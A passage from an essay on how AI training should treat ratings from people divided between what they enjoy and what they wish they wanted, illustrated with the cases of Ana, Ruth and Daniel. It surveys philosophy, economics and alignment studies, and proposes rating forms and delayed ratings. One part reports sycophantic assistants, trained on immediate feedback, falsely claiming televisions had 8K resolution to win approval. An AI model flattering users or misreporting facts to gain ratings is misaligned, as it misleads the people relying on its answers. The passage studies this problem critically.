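Suppose Ana gives an answer a thumbs-up on Monday and regrets it on Friday because an editor has rejected the draft. She didn't know on Monday that the draft was in trouble, so she might still defend the click. Her regret shows that the answer was bad, but not that she was divided when she approved it. Some of the regrets in the Claude study may be like this. The messages people regretted sending had often led to rejection, blocking or a worse quarrel, and a user whose message had won her partner back might never have complained about its wording. Other users said the messages had felt like "playing someone else's game", which sounds more like disowning the act itself.

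People sometimes revise their choices without learning anything new. Braghieri (2026) reports an experiment in which some Facebook users got a convenient tool for reconsidering which news pages they followed. They made large changes even when they received no new information about the pages, and their choices moved closer to their stated preferences. Information had no effect unless they also got the tool. This gives some support to the view that people's behavior can lag behind what they want, but inner conflict needn't be the reason, since some users may never have got around to updating an old list.

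To separate these cases, researchers would need to know how people felt about their own approval when they gave it. Cheng and colleagues asked about quality, trust and plans to return. The Claude data contain a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and anything the user wrote. Milli and colleagues came closest by asking what people wanted to see, but someone can want to see a tweet and wish she didn't want to. None of these studies reports asking people whether they were glad to have the preferences they expressed.

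Later regret would be much easier to interpret if people were also asked, when they rate an answer, whether they want to enjoy it. Suppose Ana and Ben both give a thumbs-up on Monday to an AI's praise of their drafts, but Ana says she wishes she enjoyed the praise less, while Ben says he is happy to enjoy it. If both regret the rating on Friday, they have probably learned something about their drafts. If people like Ana regret it far more often than people like Ben, they were probably already conflicted when they gave the rating.

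## Which side of a divided person should training serve?

A developer who knew exactly how Ana is divided would still have to decide which of her desires to serve. Serving the second-order desire seems like the obvious choice in her case, because candor about the draft would probably do her good, but the same rule looks much worse when we apply it to other people.

Ruth has a free Sunday and asks an assistant to plan it. The assistant suggests a walk, a nap and a novel. She gives the plan a thumbs-up, but her strict conscience condemns even harmless rest, and she wishes she didn't want to rest. Daniel's family taught him to be ashamed of his attraction to other men. When a man he likes invites him to dinner, he asks the assistant what to do. It treats the attraction as ordinary and encourages him to go if he wants to. Daniel gives the answer a thumbs-up too, but wishes it hadn't pleased him.

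Ana, Ruth and Daniel each acted on a first-order desire and have a second-order desire to be rid of it. A developer who always sided with the second-order desire would give Ana candor, Ruth a list of chores, and Daniel tips for avoiding the man. One who always followed their clicks would serve Ruth and Daniel well but flatter Ana. Developers therefore need a better guide than whether a desire is first-order or second-order, and philosophers and economists have proposed several.

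### What would they want if they knew more?

Someone who reaches for a glass of bleach wants to drink it only because she thinks it is water. A helpful assistant would bring her water. On one view, what is good for people is what they would want if they were properly informed. The forum post *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, by crazy88 and a co-author, traces the general idea back to the philosopher Henry Sidgwick in 1874.

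Richard Brandt turned the idea into a procedure in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He proposed exposing a desire to the relevant facts, repeatedly and vividly, and called a desire rational if it survives this "cognitive psychotherapy". Ana's love of praise might shrink as she pictured an editor returning the unrevised draft. Brandt also distrusted aversions that people absorb from others' disapproval, without any experience of the thing itself. Ruth's shame might fade as she pictured how a day off affects her and her work, and Daniel's might fade as he pictured the ordinary lives of couples like the one he might belong to.

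Information changes what people need, though. A fully informed Ana would know what is wrong with the middle of her draft, so she wouldn't want feedback. Peter Railton avoided this problem in 1986 by treating the informed person as an adviser to the actual one. On his account, a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he saw his actual situation with full information and no errors of reasoning. The informed Ana would presumably want the real Ana to want candor.

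In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a similar goal for a very powerful AI system, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. The system would be guided by what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and "were more the people we wished we were". That last condition is risky for Ruth, who wishes she were tireless, because a Ruth closer to that ideal may condemn rest more firmly than she does now. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argue more generally, in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, that conditions such as calm reflection and full information are themselves meta-preferences, and that some people may feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives.

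David Sobel raised four objections to the informed adviser in 1994. Ana's outlook changes over the years, so she has many possible informed selves who may disagree. Some lives can be judged only from the inside, and living one changes how a person judges the next. So the adviser would have to live each life, forget it, and remember them all at the end, when her verdict might not accurately reflect how each life felt at the time. The process might also drive her insane, or after so much perfection she might decide that the real Ana would be better off dead. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that such an adviser could be so unlike the actual person that her opinion would have no special authority.

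These objections are more serious for a definition of a person's good than for a practical guide to it. As crazy88 and their co-author note, a definition has to give a plausible answer in every case, while an AI system only needs a method that is accurate enough to be useful. For example, Ana doesn't have to live every possible life to learn that praise stops her from revising for a week.

But Daniel could learn every relevant fact and still feel ashamed, and Brandt would then have to call his shame rational. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that informed preferences in general have the same problem, since someone with good information and good reasoning could still have almost any aim, including harming themselves.

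A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* suggests judging a person's possible future desires by her present values. He points out that he would think heroin an excellent idea if he were addicted to it, but he doesn't want an AI system to treat that as a reason to give it to him. His rule would also stop an assistant from flattering Ana for a year and then citing her new love of flattery as justification. The rule works badly for Ruth, because her present values lead her to condemn rest.

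### Is there a truer preference underneath?

When people's choices are inconsistent, many behavioral economists similarly try to work out what those people would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that this approach assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside each person's faulty psychology, and that there is no reason to believe such an agent exists.

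Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who picks cream cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They then give him the intelligence of Einstein, the self-control of Gandhi and a memory containing every published fact. He now knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. Infante and colleagues know of no argument that these facts must determine a single correct choice. If they don't, the improved Joe makes no mistake by following his inclination to take whichever is more prominent, and removing his errors hasn't uncovered a hidden preference between cake and fruit.

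In one experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 for it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. The difference looks irrational, but here too the data don't show which price is mistaken.

Sugden's alternative is to respect people's choices without looking for preferences behind them. On this view, public officials are the agents of citizens, who may want their choices respected even when those choices depend on the setting. A developer who took this view would count Ana's thumbs-up as it stands, and Ruth's and Daniel's too. The best thing about this approach is that nobody would tell them what they really want.

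Some defenders of the economists' project reply that it needs no inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* bases the project on structural rationality, meaning whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than on how people actually reason. The philosopher Daniel Hausman had also defended a version of the project. In their reply to him, *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante and colleagues acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticize.

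Ana complains about her own choices, whereas an economist has to infer that something is wrong with Joe's. Infante and colleagues accept that a model of two competing systems is perhaps reasonable for drug users who repeatedly try to quit and fail. Ana has also made more than one choice. If she told the assistant on Sunday to be blunt and then clicked the thumbs-up on Monday, respect for her choices doesn't settle which one to follow.

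A cafeteria respects Joe's choice of cake by letting him eat it. A developer who trains on Ana's click also changes what the assistant will offer her next time, a change she didn't choose and may not have thought about.

### Acting only where choices agree

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, also want to base welfare on choice, but they don't try to rank every pair of options. They write x P* y, meaning that x is unambiguously chosen over y, if the person never chooses y when x is available. This must hold in every setting that counts, whatever the time of day, the order of the options or the default.

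The relation P* provably never goes in a circle, so it can't lead a planner from A to B to C and back to A. If the person picks an option from a menu in any setting that counts, P* also never ranks another option on that menu above it. Among relations with this second property, P* makes the most comparisons.

In the earlier example, Ana's two states rank the praising, mixed and candid answers in opposite orders, so P* ranks none of them above another. If the developer adds the clumsier version of the mixed answer, P* ranks the original above it, because Ana never picks the clumsy one when the original is available. The developer would learn to avoid clumsy writing, which is useful, but not which of the three answers to favor.

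The same problem arises when choices change over time. Suppose Ruth plans on Saturday to spend Sunday on chores, but chooses to rest when Sunday comes. Bernheim and Rangel describe two views of such reversals. Some people trust the earlier choice because it was made at a distance from the temptation. Others trust the later one because they think people properly appreciate a reward only in the moment. The first view sounds right for Ana and the second for Ruth. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy".

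They do allow an analyst to exclude some choices, such as those made when someone was confused or manipulated, and they ask for an explicit justification. If the developer excluded everything Ana chose while seeking praise, P* would rank candor first and praise last. But the developer still lacks a justification for excluding those choices.

Daniel's case suggests a different worry, about choices that are consistent. If he turns down every invitation from a man, whether or not his family might find out, he unambiguously chooses to stay at home, but he does so out of shame. Gabriel quotes Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities and little hope may be more easily reconciled to deprivation than luckier people. P* clearly ranks staying at home above going out only if shame has led Daniel to refuse every time, since even one accepted dinner would make the ranking uncertain.

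An economist who can't rank two policies may be able to leave things as they are, but an assistant still has to say something about Ana's draft. If the developer doesn't train the model on disputed comparisons, its existing behavior will remain. In the small models that Yang and colleagues studied, that behavior included plenty of flattery.

### Something for each side

Perhaps the assistant shouldn't favor either side. Ana's desires for encouragement and for criticism can both be reasonable, and a developer who isn't sure which one deserves priority can limit the harm from a wrong choice by giving weight to both. Franklin and colleagues caution that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong first-order preference.

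The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about groups of people in 1955 that also applies to the sides of one person. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe how AI researchers use it. Suppose that each side's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and so do the assistant's. Suppose also that the assistant prefers one outcome to another whenever both sides do. If the two sides share the same beliefs, the assistant's utility for any outcome x must then be a weighted sum:

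U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x)

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued for equal ones by imagining someone who doesn't know which member of society she will be, but Ana knows that she will be in both of her states, and roughly how often. The exact weights may not matter much, since the mixed answer in the earlier example had the highest average value over a wide range of weights.

To assign weights, we also have to list the sides, and the result depends on how many we list. If we describe Ruth's conscience as one voice, it gets half the weight against her wish to rest. If we describe it as two voices, her father's and her first employer's, it could get two-thirds, though nothing about Ruth has changed. A therapist who works with parts might find several more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a related objection to adding up the preferences of a person's past, present and future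 selves. They think it overlooks the practical unity that makes someone a person rather than just a series of moments.

Bargaining might do better than averaging. crazy88 and the co-author adapt a model inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which many versions of a person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, form a parliament where they vote and trade. Ana's reflective side might give up candor during a terrible week in return for candor before every deadline. Each side would then get its way where it cares most, which sounds better than always giving her lukewarm answers. But if most of the possible versions of a person would have gone mad, a parliament chosen at random could be controlled by mad versions. A commenter on the post also asks why we should accept a parliament for comparing one person's selves if we don't accept it for comparing different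 people.

A compromise suits Ruth fairly well. The assistant could suggest two small chores and then the novel, and she would lose little. It doesn't suit Daniel, because a compromise between treating his attraction as ordinary and treating it as shameful would mean treating it as slightly shameful. No assistant should do that just because he would half agree. Compromise makes sense between desires that each respond to something worth caring about, as Arpaly's cases suggested, and someone has to judge whether they do.

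### What would a good assistant do?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people's preferences are the wrong target. Preferences come from values and reasons, they change over time, and oppressive or addictive surroundings can distort them. They think an AI system should instead follow the standards that suit its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should do what a good assistant would do.

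They suggest that a good assistant doesn't claim to be certain about what someone values, or assume that her preferences in one setting carry over to another. When she faces a hard choice, it helps her make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is better. It recognizes that her values can matter more than her immediate request, and it lets those values change without manipulating them. It also respects other people, so it might try to calm someone who is angry and wants to hurt others.

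This makes the three cases easier because the assistant can start from what each person asked for. Ana asked for feedback, which should include what doesn't work, so the assistant can tell her about the middle section without first deciding whether her love of praise is truly hers. If she had asked for a kind word after a bad week, the job would be different. Ruth asked for a plan for a free day, and that plan can include a nap. If she had asked for chores instead, the assistant could list them and perhaps mention that none of them is urgent. The assistant should give Daniel accurate information without hinting that he has anything to be ashamed of or pressuring him to accept the invitation.

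Ratings would still be useful, but as evidence about the standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already use ratings this way, even if they describe them as human preferences. Annotators usually judge how well an answer follows instructions or avoids harm, not how much they would enjoy it. The assistant would also have to learn each user's preferences, but the developer would treat this as a separate task from learning how to help.

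But people disagree about what a good assistant does. In Daniel's hometown, most people might say that a good assistant would talk him out of the dinner. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognize that social norms can be oppressive. They want everyone with a stake in an AI system to negotiate its standards, and they favor standards that can be justified to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. Daniel could reasonably reject a standard that treats his attraction as a fault. His family might reject the opposite standard, and the dispute would then be about whether their objection is reasonable.

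Even so, the role-based approach handles these three people better than the other approaches do. It leaves a moral disagreement about Daniel, but one that people can argue about openly. A developer who inferred his "true" preference from his clicks would have to make the same moral judgment without admitting it.

### Who decides what counts as a temptation?

Somebody has to decide that Ana's love of praise is a temptation but Ruth's wish for a nap isn't. If the developer decides, it gains power over how millions of people see their own desires.

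Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who defend gentle forms of paternalism, argue that such power is unavoidable. In their cafeteria example, customers tend to take whatever is displayed most prominently, and the director has to display something. They think she should choose the arrangement that makes customers better off "as judged by themselves". Similarly, a developer can't build an assistant that has no tendency to praise or criticize.

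Infante and colleagues object that this argument can disguise what the director is doing. A parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate openly overrules him for the sake of his health. The chocolate really is pleasant, so the child isn't making a mistake in wanting it. But a planner who calls an adult's choice an error can overrule it and describe this as helping. A developer who discards Ana's thumbs-up as a mistake can likewise claim to be obeying her, which makes it harder for her to object.

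The labels are also easy to abuse. A company that earns more when people chat longer could describe a user's wish to log off as an overly strict conscience, like Ruth's, and the urge to keep chatting as harmless rest. Conitzer and colleagues' warning about correcting inconvenient ratings applies here.

A developer who ignores the question of which side to serve still exercises power over users. Counting clicks favors whichever side of a person does the clicking, and the developer influences which side that is by choosing when the button appears and what users are asked. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) find a similar evasion in research on recommender systems. Researchers justify these systems by saying that they satisfy users' preferences, but the field has no coherent account of how preferences, choices and welfare are related.

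Franklin and colleagues point out that behavior shapes preferences as well as expressing them, so a system that adapts to what people do, such as what they click, can also change what they want. They argue that people also have preferences about how their preferences change. Ana might be happy to grow fonder of criticism by practicing with tough readers, but furious to learn that an assistant had been conditioning her to like it.

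One way to limit the developer's power is to have the assistant persuade people openly. Hausman and Brynn Welch criticize nudges and contrast them with rational persuasion. If the assistant tells Ana that she seems to stop revising after compliments, she can disagree, but if the developer quietly removes compliments from the assistant's answers, she may never know that anyone made a decision about her.

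An assistant can also grant a wish without agreeing with the judgment behind it. If Ruth asks for a packed schedule or Daniel asks for a polite way to decline the dinner, the assistant can help without telling Ruth that rest is lazy or Daniel that he was right to be ashamed. A developer therefore doesn't have to settle whether a desire is a temptation every time someone treats it as one.

### When one person's restraint binds others

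Someone who puts her savings where she can't reach them restricts only herself. If she rates a model's responses, her ratings can affect others, because the developer uses them to train a model that other people also use.

Suppose 100 people compare a praising answer with a candid one, and all of them pick praise. Sixty are like Ana and wish that praise moved them less, and forty are like Ben and are glad that it moves them. If a well-meaning developer counts each person's second-order desire instead of their choice, candor wins by 60 to 40, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a score about 0.41 higher. If the model initially gives the two answers equally often, training with β (the setting that limits drift) at 0.1 makes it candid 98% of the time. Ben and the others like him, who picked praise and were glad to want it, then get it only about 2% of the time.

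Counting the choices as made would disadvantage the sixty people who wish they could do without praise, because the model would praise everyone. As long as everyone gets the same model, each group's ratings affect the responses the other receives.

The effect is worse for Daniel's ratings. Suppose many men who share his shame give a thumbs-down to any answer that treats love between men as ordinary, only to be less tempted themselves. Because of their ratings, a man who feels no shame would get a colder answer when he asks about his own boyfriend. Gabriel warns that automatically counting preferences about other people's conduct can restrict those people's freedom. Daniel may not care what other men do, but pooling the ratings gives his wish about himself the same effect as a wish to control them.

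Choosing raters carefully doesn't necessarily prevent this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that developers might prioritize annotators whom a possible harm would affect most directly, partly because they tend to know more about it. That is sensible for judging insults, which a majority might overlook. But the people a stigma affects most directly include those who have come to believe it, so a panel of men like Daniel could recommend the answers that hurt men like him.

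This is a reason to apply a person's wish for restraint to the answers she herself receives. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would let a personal assistant promote its user's interests and values as long as it doesn't harm other people. A blunt assistant for Ana harms nobody, and Ben can still have an encouraging one.

New users haven't asked for either, so the developer still needs a default. It could choose the one whose faults people are more likely to notice. For feedback on drafts, that favors candor, delivered kindly. A user who gets more criticism than she wants will usually know it and can ask the assistant to be gentler, but she may take flattery for an honest opinion, as many of Cheng and colleagues' participants apparently did, and then she has no reason to ask for a change. For Ruth's Sunday, it favors the nap, because a person with a strict conscience will notice if the plan leaves out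 the chores, but if it lists them, she may just conclude that she ought to be doing them.

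## How can a rater be asked about both sides?

Developers can't weigh Ana's desires against each other if they only ask about one of them. Suppose she sees the praising, mixed and candid answers side by side. Her choice could depend on the question:

- "Which do you prefer?" She picks the praising answer, because she enjoys it most.
- "Which would you want to have preferred?" She picks the candid one, because she wishes praise moved her less.
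- "Which would you want an assistant to give you in general?" She picks the mixed one, because she is now thinking of her bad weeks as well as her good ones.

These answers are consistent because the first is about what appeals to her now, the second is about her own desires, and the third is a policy for many occasions. But no wording suits everyone. If a developer asks Ruth what she would want to have preferred, she will choose the chores over the nap, so that question favors her strict conscience.

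### What do different questions pick up?

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system. When they then chose which one they most wanted to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic system. These people tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. A different system might have won if the researchers had asked which was most useful.

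Scores can give a different impression from choices. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people rated conversations with an especially sycophantic chatbot as, if anything, slightly less useful and enjoyable than conversations with an ordinary one. The ordinary chatbot was already somewhat sycophantic, so these ratings don't show that people disliked flattery.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of the model GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, two were told to be agreeable, to different degrees, and one was told to put accuracy before agreement. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions with a version of the model, and in another, 198 got feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. But in a separate test, where a simulated user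 kept pressing for a wrong answer, that version was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions.

Naveed and Fain contrast their ratings with an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than anything else they wanted from AI. The survey and the experiments involved different people, so the contrast doesn't show that any one person had Ana's conflict, though it resembles that conflict on a large scale. Someone can also want a truthful assistant without expecting to enjoy it. The final emails were about equally good whichever version people used, so those who were happier with a softer version weren't clearly giving anything up.

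Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether a question's wording changes the standard people use to answer it. People learned a simple delivery game, then compared short drives by a vehicle in it. "Which path do you prefer?" could mean the path that earned more points or the one with better decisions. The researchers changed only the question, to steer people toward one standard or another. This had a significant effect for some standards in some settings, but not for all. Training people to apply a standard worked better, though people trained on the more demanding one didn't apply it in a new game, perhaps because they were tired.

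Raters also respond to what they think the rating is for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people who knew they were training a system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it better norms. If Ana knows that her rating will train the assistant, she may rate praise lower even though she loved it. The developer would then learn something about her second-order desire but very little about her enjoyment.

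A developer also needs to know whether the praise was deserved. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human choices and found that the answers people preferred were somewhat more validating on average. But the difference varied between collections and was often largest where agreement was appropriate. So a rater who prefers an agreeable answer is not always being vain.

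### A form with five questions

A developer could ask about these things separately. Here is a short form for users who have just read an answer to their own question:

1. How much did you enjoy this answer? (0 = not at all, 10 = very much)
2. How well does it do what you asked for? (0 = badly, 10 = very well, or "can't tell yet")
3. How do you feel about your reaction in question 1? (−5 = I wish I reacted differently, 5 = I'm glad I react this way, or "never thought about it")
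4. How torn do you feel about this answer? (0 = not at all, 10 = very)
5. Next time you ask for something like this, do you want an answer like this one? (yes, no, or "it depends", with room to explain)

Question 1 records liking, question 3 records endorsement and question 4 records conflict. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla have just read praise of their drafts, and Ruth has read the plan for her Sunday. All four would click the thumbs-up, but they might fill in the form like this:

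| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Enjoyment | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| 2. Does what I asked | 3 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| 3. Feeling about my reaction | −4 | 4 | never thought about it | −5 |
| 4. Torn | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 5. Again next time? | no | yes | yes | no |

Question 3 distinguishes Ana from Ben. Question 2 distinguishes Ana from Ruth, which no question about second-order desires could do. Ana doubts the praise served its purpose, while Ruth thinks the plan suits a free day and objects only to her own pleasure in it. This won't always work, because a strict enough conscience could also lead Ruth to give a lower answer to question 2.

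The question about enjoyment should come first, since Ana may report less enjoyment once she has thought about whether she approves. The form doesn't suit paid annotators who judge replies to somebody else, because their enjoyment matters much less. If it appeared after every answer, only unusually patient users would fill it in, so it would be better to show it after a small random sample of answers and keep the thumbs for the rest.

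The form still depends on Ana's state when she fills it in. Other methods change the timing, the information she has, or the help she gets in thinking it over:

| Method | What it mostly picks up | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Whatever moved her at the time | One click | The click could mean almost anything |
| Five-question form | Enjoyment, and her view of it | Perhaps a minute | She gives respectable answers |
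| Rating days later | Her view once the mood has passed | Reminders, lost replies, less privacy | Her later view is also biased |
| Rating after a simulated outcome | Her view of the likely consequences | A model that predicts them | The prediction is wrong for her |
| Interview | Values she can put into words | 15 minutes or more | The interviewer suggests the answers |

### Asking again later

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that prompts people to rate a chatbot's answer immediately, then again when they open an email that seems related to it. Eight people used it for two weeks. Of 182 conversations, 71 received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Trust changed in 40 of these, falling in 32. Perceived accuracy changed in 23, falling in 20.

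The study is too small to show how common such changes are. Only the change in trust was statistically significant, and only barely (p = 0.045), which is weak evidence when the researchers tested five measures on eight people. Over two-thirds of the conversations were about homework.

The participants' reasons are more informative. One had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy on ChatGPT's word, then learned that the policy no longer applied. Others had tried out code or ideas. They lowered their ratings because of what they had learned. Finding this out required the extension to read emails and keep a browsing history on each person's computer, although participants could refuse to share the history. More than half of the conversations lacked at least one of the ratings. If people tend to skip follow-ups about advice that embarrassed them, the remaining ratings will be too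 high.

A single follow-up can also miss harm that builds up gradually. Anderson and colleagues describe someone who keeps asking an assistant for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. Each comforting answer may be fine, but over several weeks the answers can delay an honest look at the relationship. Anderson and colleagues suggest that developers contact willing users days or weeks later, at first only to evaluate models. It might be useful to ask Ana whether a month of feedback improved her writing.

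### Hindsight without the wait

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, try to get the benefits of hindsight without making people live through the consequences. They start from a flaw in immediate ratings. A person who rates advice before acting on it has to guess how things will turn out, and the assistant can influence that guess. In simplified form:

Immediate rating ≈ expected benefit, given what the user believes after the conversation

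Hindsight rating ≈ expected benefit, given a separate prediction of what will happen

An assistant that raises false hopes gets a better immediate rating. In the researchers' method, a language model predicts the outcome without relying on what the assistant told the user, and the evaluator sees this prediction before rating the assistant. The prediction may be wrong, but the assistant can't distort it to get a better rating.

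The main tests used shopping assistants. During training, another language model played the customers and the judges, providing 10,000 comparisons. As training on immediate feedback went on, customers' satisfaction rose while their actual benefit fell. In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution, but none of the televisions had it. The assistant trained on immediate feedback said that two did, while the assistant trained with simulated hindsight correctly said that none did.

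The researchers then had 200 people use the two kinds of assistant in 10 shopping scenarios. Participants received a requirement, asked about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the assistant. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement, rated the assistant again, and chose whether to keep or return the item. The researchers used that choice to measure regret.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated hindsight |
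|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The benefit was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable item. For a suitable item, it was the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid. Someone who paid $500 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one cost $400 would get a benefit of 0.8.

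A developer who saw only the first row would think the assistants were equally good. But these shoppers had no inner conflict, since the researchers gave each a clear requirement, and those who regretted a purchase had usually bought the wrong thing. The study shows that hindsight corrects for misleading information, but not that it resolves inner conflict.

To use the method for Ana, the developer would have to predict what she does after a compliment. If the prediction is that she won't touch the draft for a week, she will probably rate the praise lower. For Ben, the right prediction might be that he writes three more pages. To predict correctly, the developer would already need to know how each of them responds to praise, which is much of what the ratings were meant to show. If the model predicted good results from candor for everyone, the developer would be treating their own opinion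 as Ana's hindsight.

Even with perfect predictions, somebody has to choose which later self does the rating. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as how much a person still supports what happened, judged by her preferences at the time of the evaluation, so the result depends on when the evaluation happens. Daniel might regret the dinner if a developer asks him at his parents' house the next day, but be grateful for it a year later.

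Outcomes can mislead people too. An editor might reject a good draft, and Ana might then blame advice that was sound. People who have adopted a false belief may also never regret it, as the study of Claude conversations suggested. Delayed ratings mainly catch mistakes that people later discover, so it would help to ask more than once and record what the person learned in between.

### Does thinking it over improve a rating?

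An interviewer can help Ana work out what she wants instead of just recording it. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested this with a language model as the interviewer. In their first study, 21 people judged whether a character in a simple farming game behaved respectfully toward the others. After they commented on a few examples, the language model guessed their criteria and suggested others, and the participants explained which ones mattered. In a second study, the researchers asked nine people what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas.

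The researchers then used each person's comments to predict their judgments of new cases. Predictions were 68% accurate with the dialogue and 59% without it in the first study, and 65% and 53% in the second. But for the self-driving car, a small neural network trained on 30 quick judgments from the same person reached 79%. People needed about 12 minutes to judge 50 cases and 18 minutes for the dialogue, so quick judgments were the better use of their time. In the farming game, though, where people's definitions of respect differed widely, the dialogue did better than 30 quick judgments.

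Participants judged the test cases after the dialogue, and several had changed their definition of respect because of the model's suggestions. The dialogue may have helped predict their judgments partly because it had shaped them.

### Interviews about values

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, interview people about their values instead of collecting ratings. They define a value as the things a person pays attention to when making a certain kind of choice, if she sees attending to them as part of living well. When Ana chooses someone to read her draft, it matters whether that person is free on Tuesday, but only for practical reasons. Paying attention to whether the reader respects her enough to be honest could be one of her values.

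A chatbot based on GPT-4 asks people what they pay attention to. If someone replies with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot can ask what good the rule protects, when they have lived by it, or whom they admire for living by it. It then writes a "values card" with a title, a summary and a list of things to pay attention to. The person can edit the card.

Next, participants read stories, also written by GPT-4, about imaginary people who move from one value to another, and say whether each person became wiser. The researchers call one value wiser than another in a given situation if someone who learned to choose by the first would no longer need the second, because the first clarifies what mattered about the second or balances it against something else. When most participants agree, the researchers link the two values in what they call a moral graph. They rank the values with PageRank, an algorithm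 for ranking web pages by the links between them, so a value ranks higher if it improves on one that people already consider wise.

The researchers tried this with 500 people representative of the United States in age, sex and politics. Each person considered one of three questions, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a values card. The graph contained 85 values and 100 links, with only one small cycle in which each value seemed wiser than the next. When participants were shown where their own value was in the graph, 89% thought its position was fair.

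Such an interview might help Ruth. If she says that nobody should rest while there is work to do, the interviewer can ask what that rule is meant to protect. She may answer that people depend on her, and realize that a nap on a free Sunday lets nobody down.

It might not help Daniel, because most people in his hometown could agree that a young man in a story became wiser when he put his family's wishes first. The researchers had GPT-4 write each story so that the change would look like a gain in wisdom, and they admit they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. Showing other participants an equally persuasive story about the opposite change would test this. If most of them agreed with that too, the link would reflect how persuasive the stories were more than what participants value.

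In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make a broader case for what they call thick models of value. They argue that a ranking of preferences mixes values with impulses, addictions and social pressure. Someone who puts her career before her relationships may be ambitious, or she may be doing what others expect. Adding meta-preferences doesn't solve this, because someone still has to decide which of them count. Written principles are also too vague. An instruction to "be helpful" doesn't settle whether an assistant should give a student the answers to a take-home exam.

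A thick model restricts what can count as a value without listing the right ones. It might require that a value be more than a means to an end, that it come from real situations, or that it improve on an earlier value in a way the person can recognize. Ana's craving for compliments would probably fail such tests, while her wish for a reader she can trust would pass.

This is a sensible way to find out why Ana wants something, but "loyalty to my family" could pass all of these tests while keeping Daniel at home. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach takes a stance on what values are and is still mostly theoretical. Their main example is the moral graph, which three of them developed. They overstate its results, reporting that 89% of participants found both the process and the output fair, when that figure covered only the position of each participant's own value in the graph.

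### Can developers trust what people say they want?

Ana may say she wants candor because it sounds better than wanting compliments. A developer could test this by offering her a setting that turns off compliments for a month. If she declines, or cancels it the next day, her wish may be weaker than it sounded, or she may have given in to temptation. If she keeps it on, she probably meant what she said. The test can help show whether a wish is sincere, but not whether it is good for the person, since Ruth would gladly sign up for a month without naps.

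Questions can also create the second-order desire they are supposed to detect, as with Brown's lawyer. One participant in the browser study said the repeated surveys had made her more aware of how affirming the chatbot was, and she became more skeptical of its praise. A developer could show question 3 to a random half of users and compare how both halves rate praise over the following weeks. If the half that saw it rated praise lower, the question had an effect, but the comparison couldn't show whether the question created a new wish or reminded people of an old one.

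Finally, interviews favor people who are good at explaining themselves. All of Blair and colleagues' participants came from one university, and even there, one relied on "vibes" in difficult cases. A language model can help by writing the values card, but people may accept a polished description that doesn't quite fit. In Wu's experiment, most participants didn't notice when they were defending an answer they had rejected. Before relying on a card, a developer could check whether it predicts the person's choices in new cases better than a stranger's card does.

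Huckleberry Finn would do badly in an interview about his principles, because he believes he ought to turn Jim in. He might do better if the interviewer asked what he noticed when he found he couldn't. This is a good reason to ask about particular choices, as the moral graph interviews do. It is also a reason to keep quick ratings even when the raters disown them.

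## How can training use a rating known to be divided?

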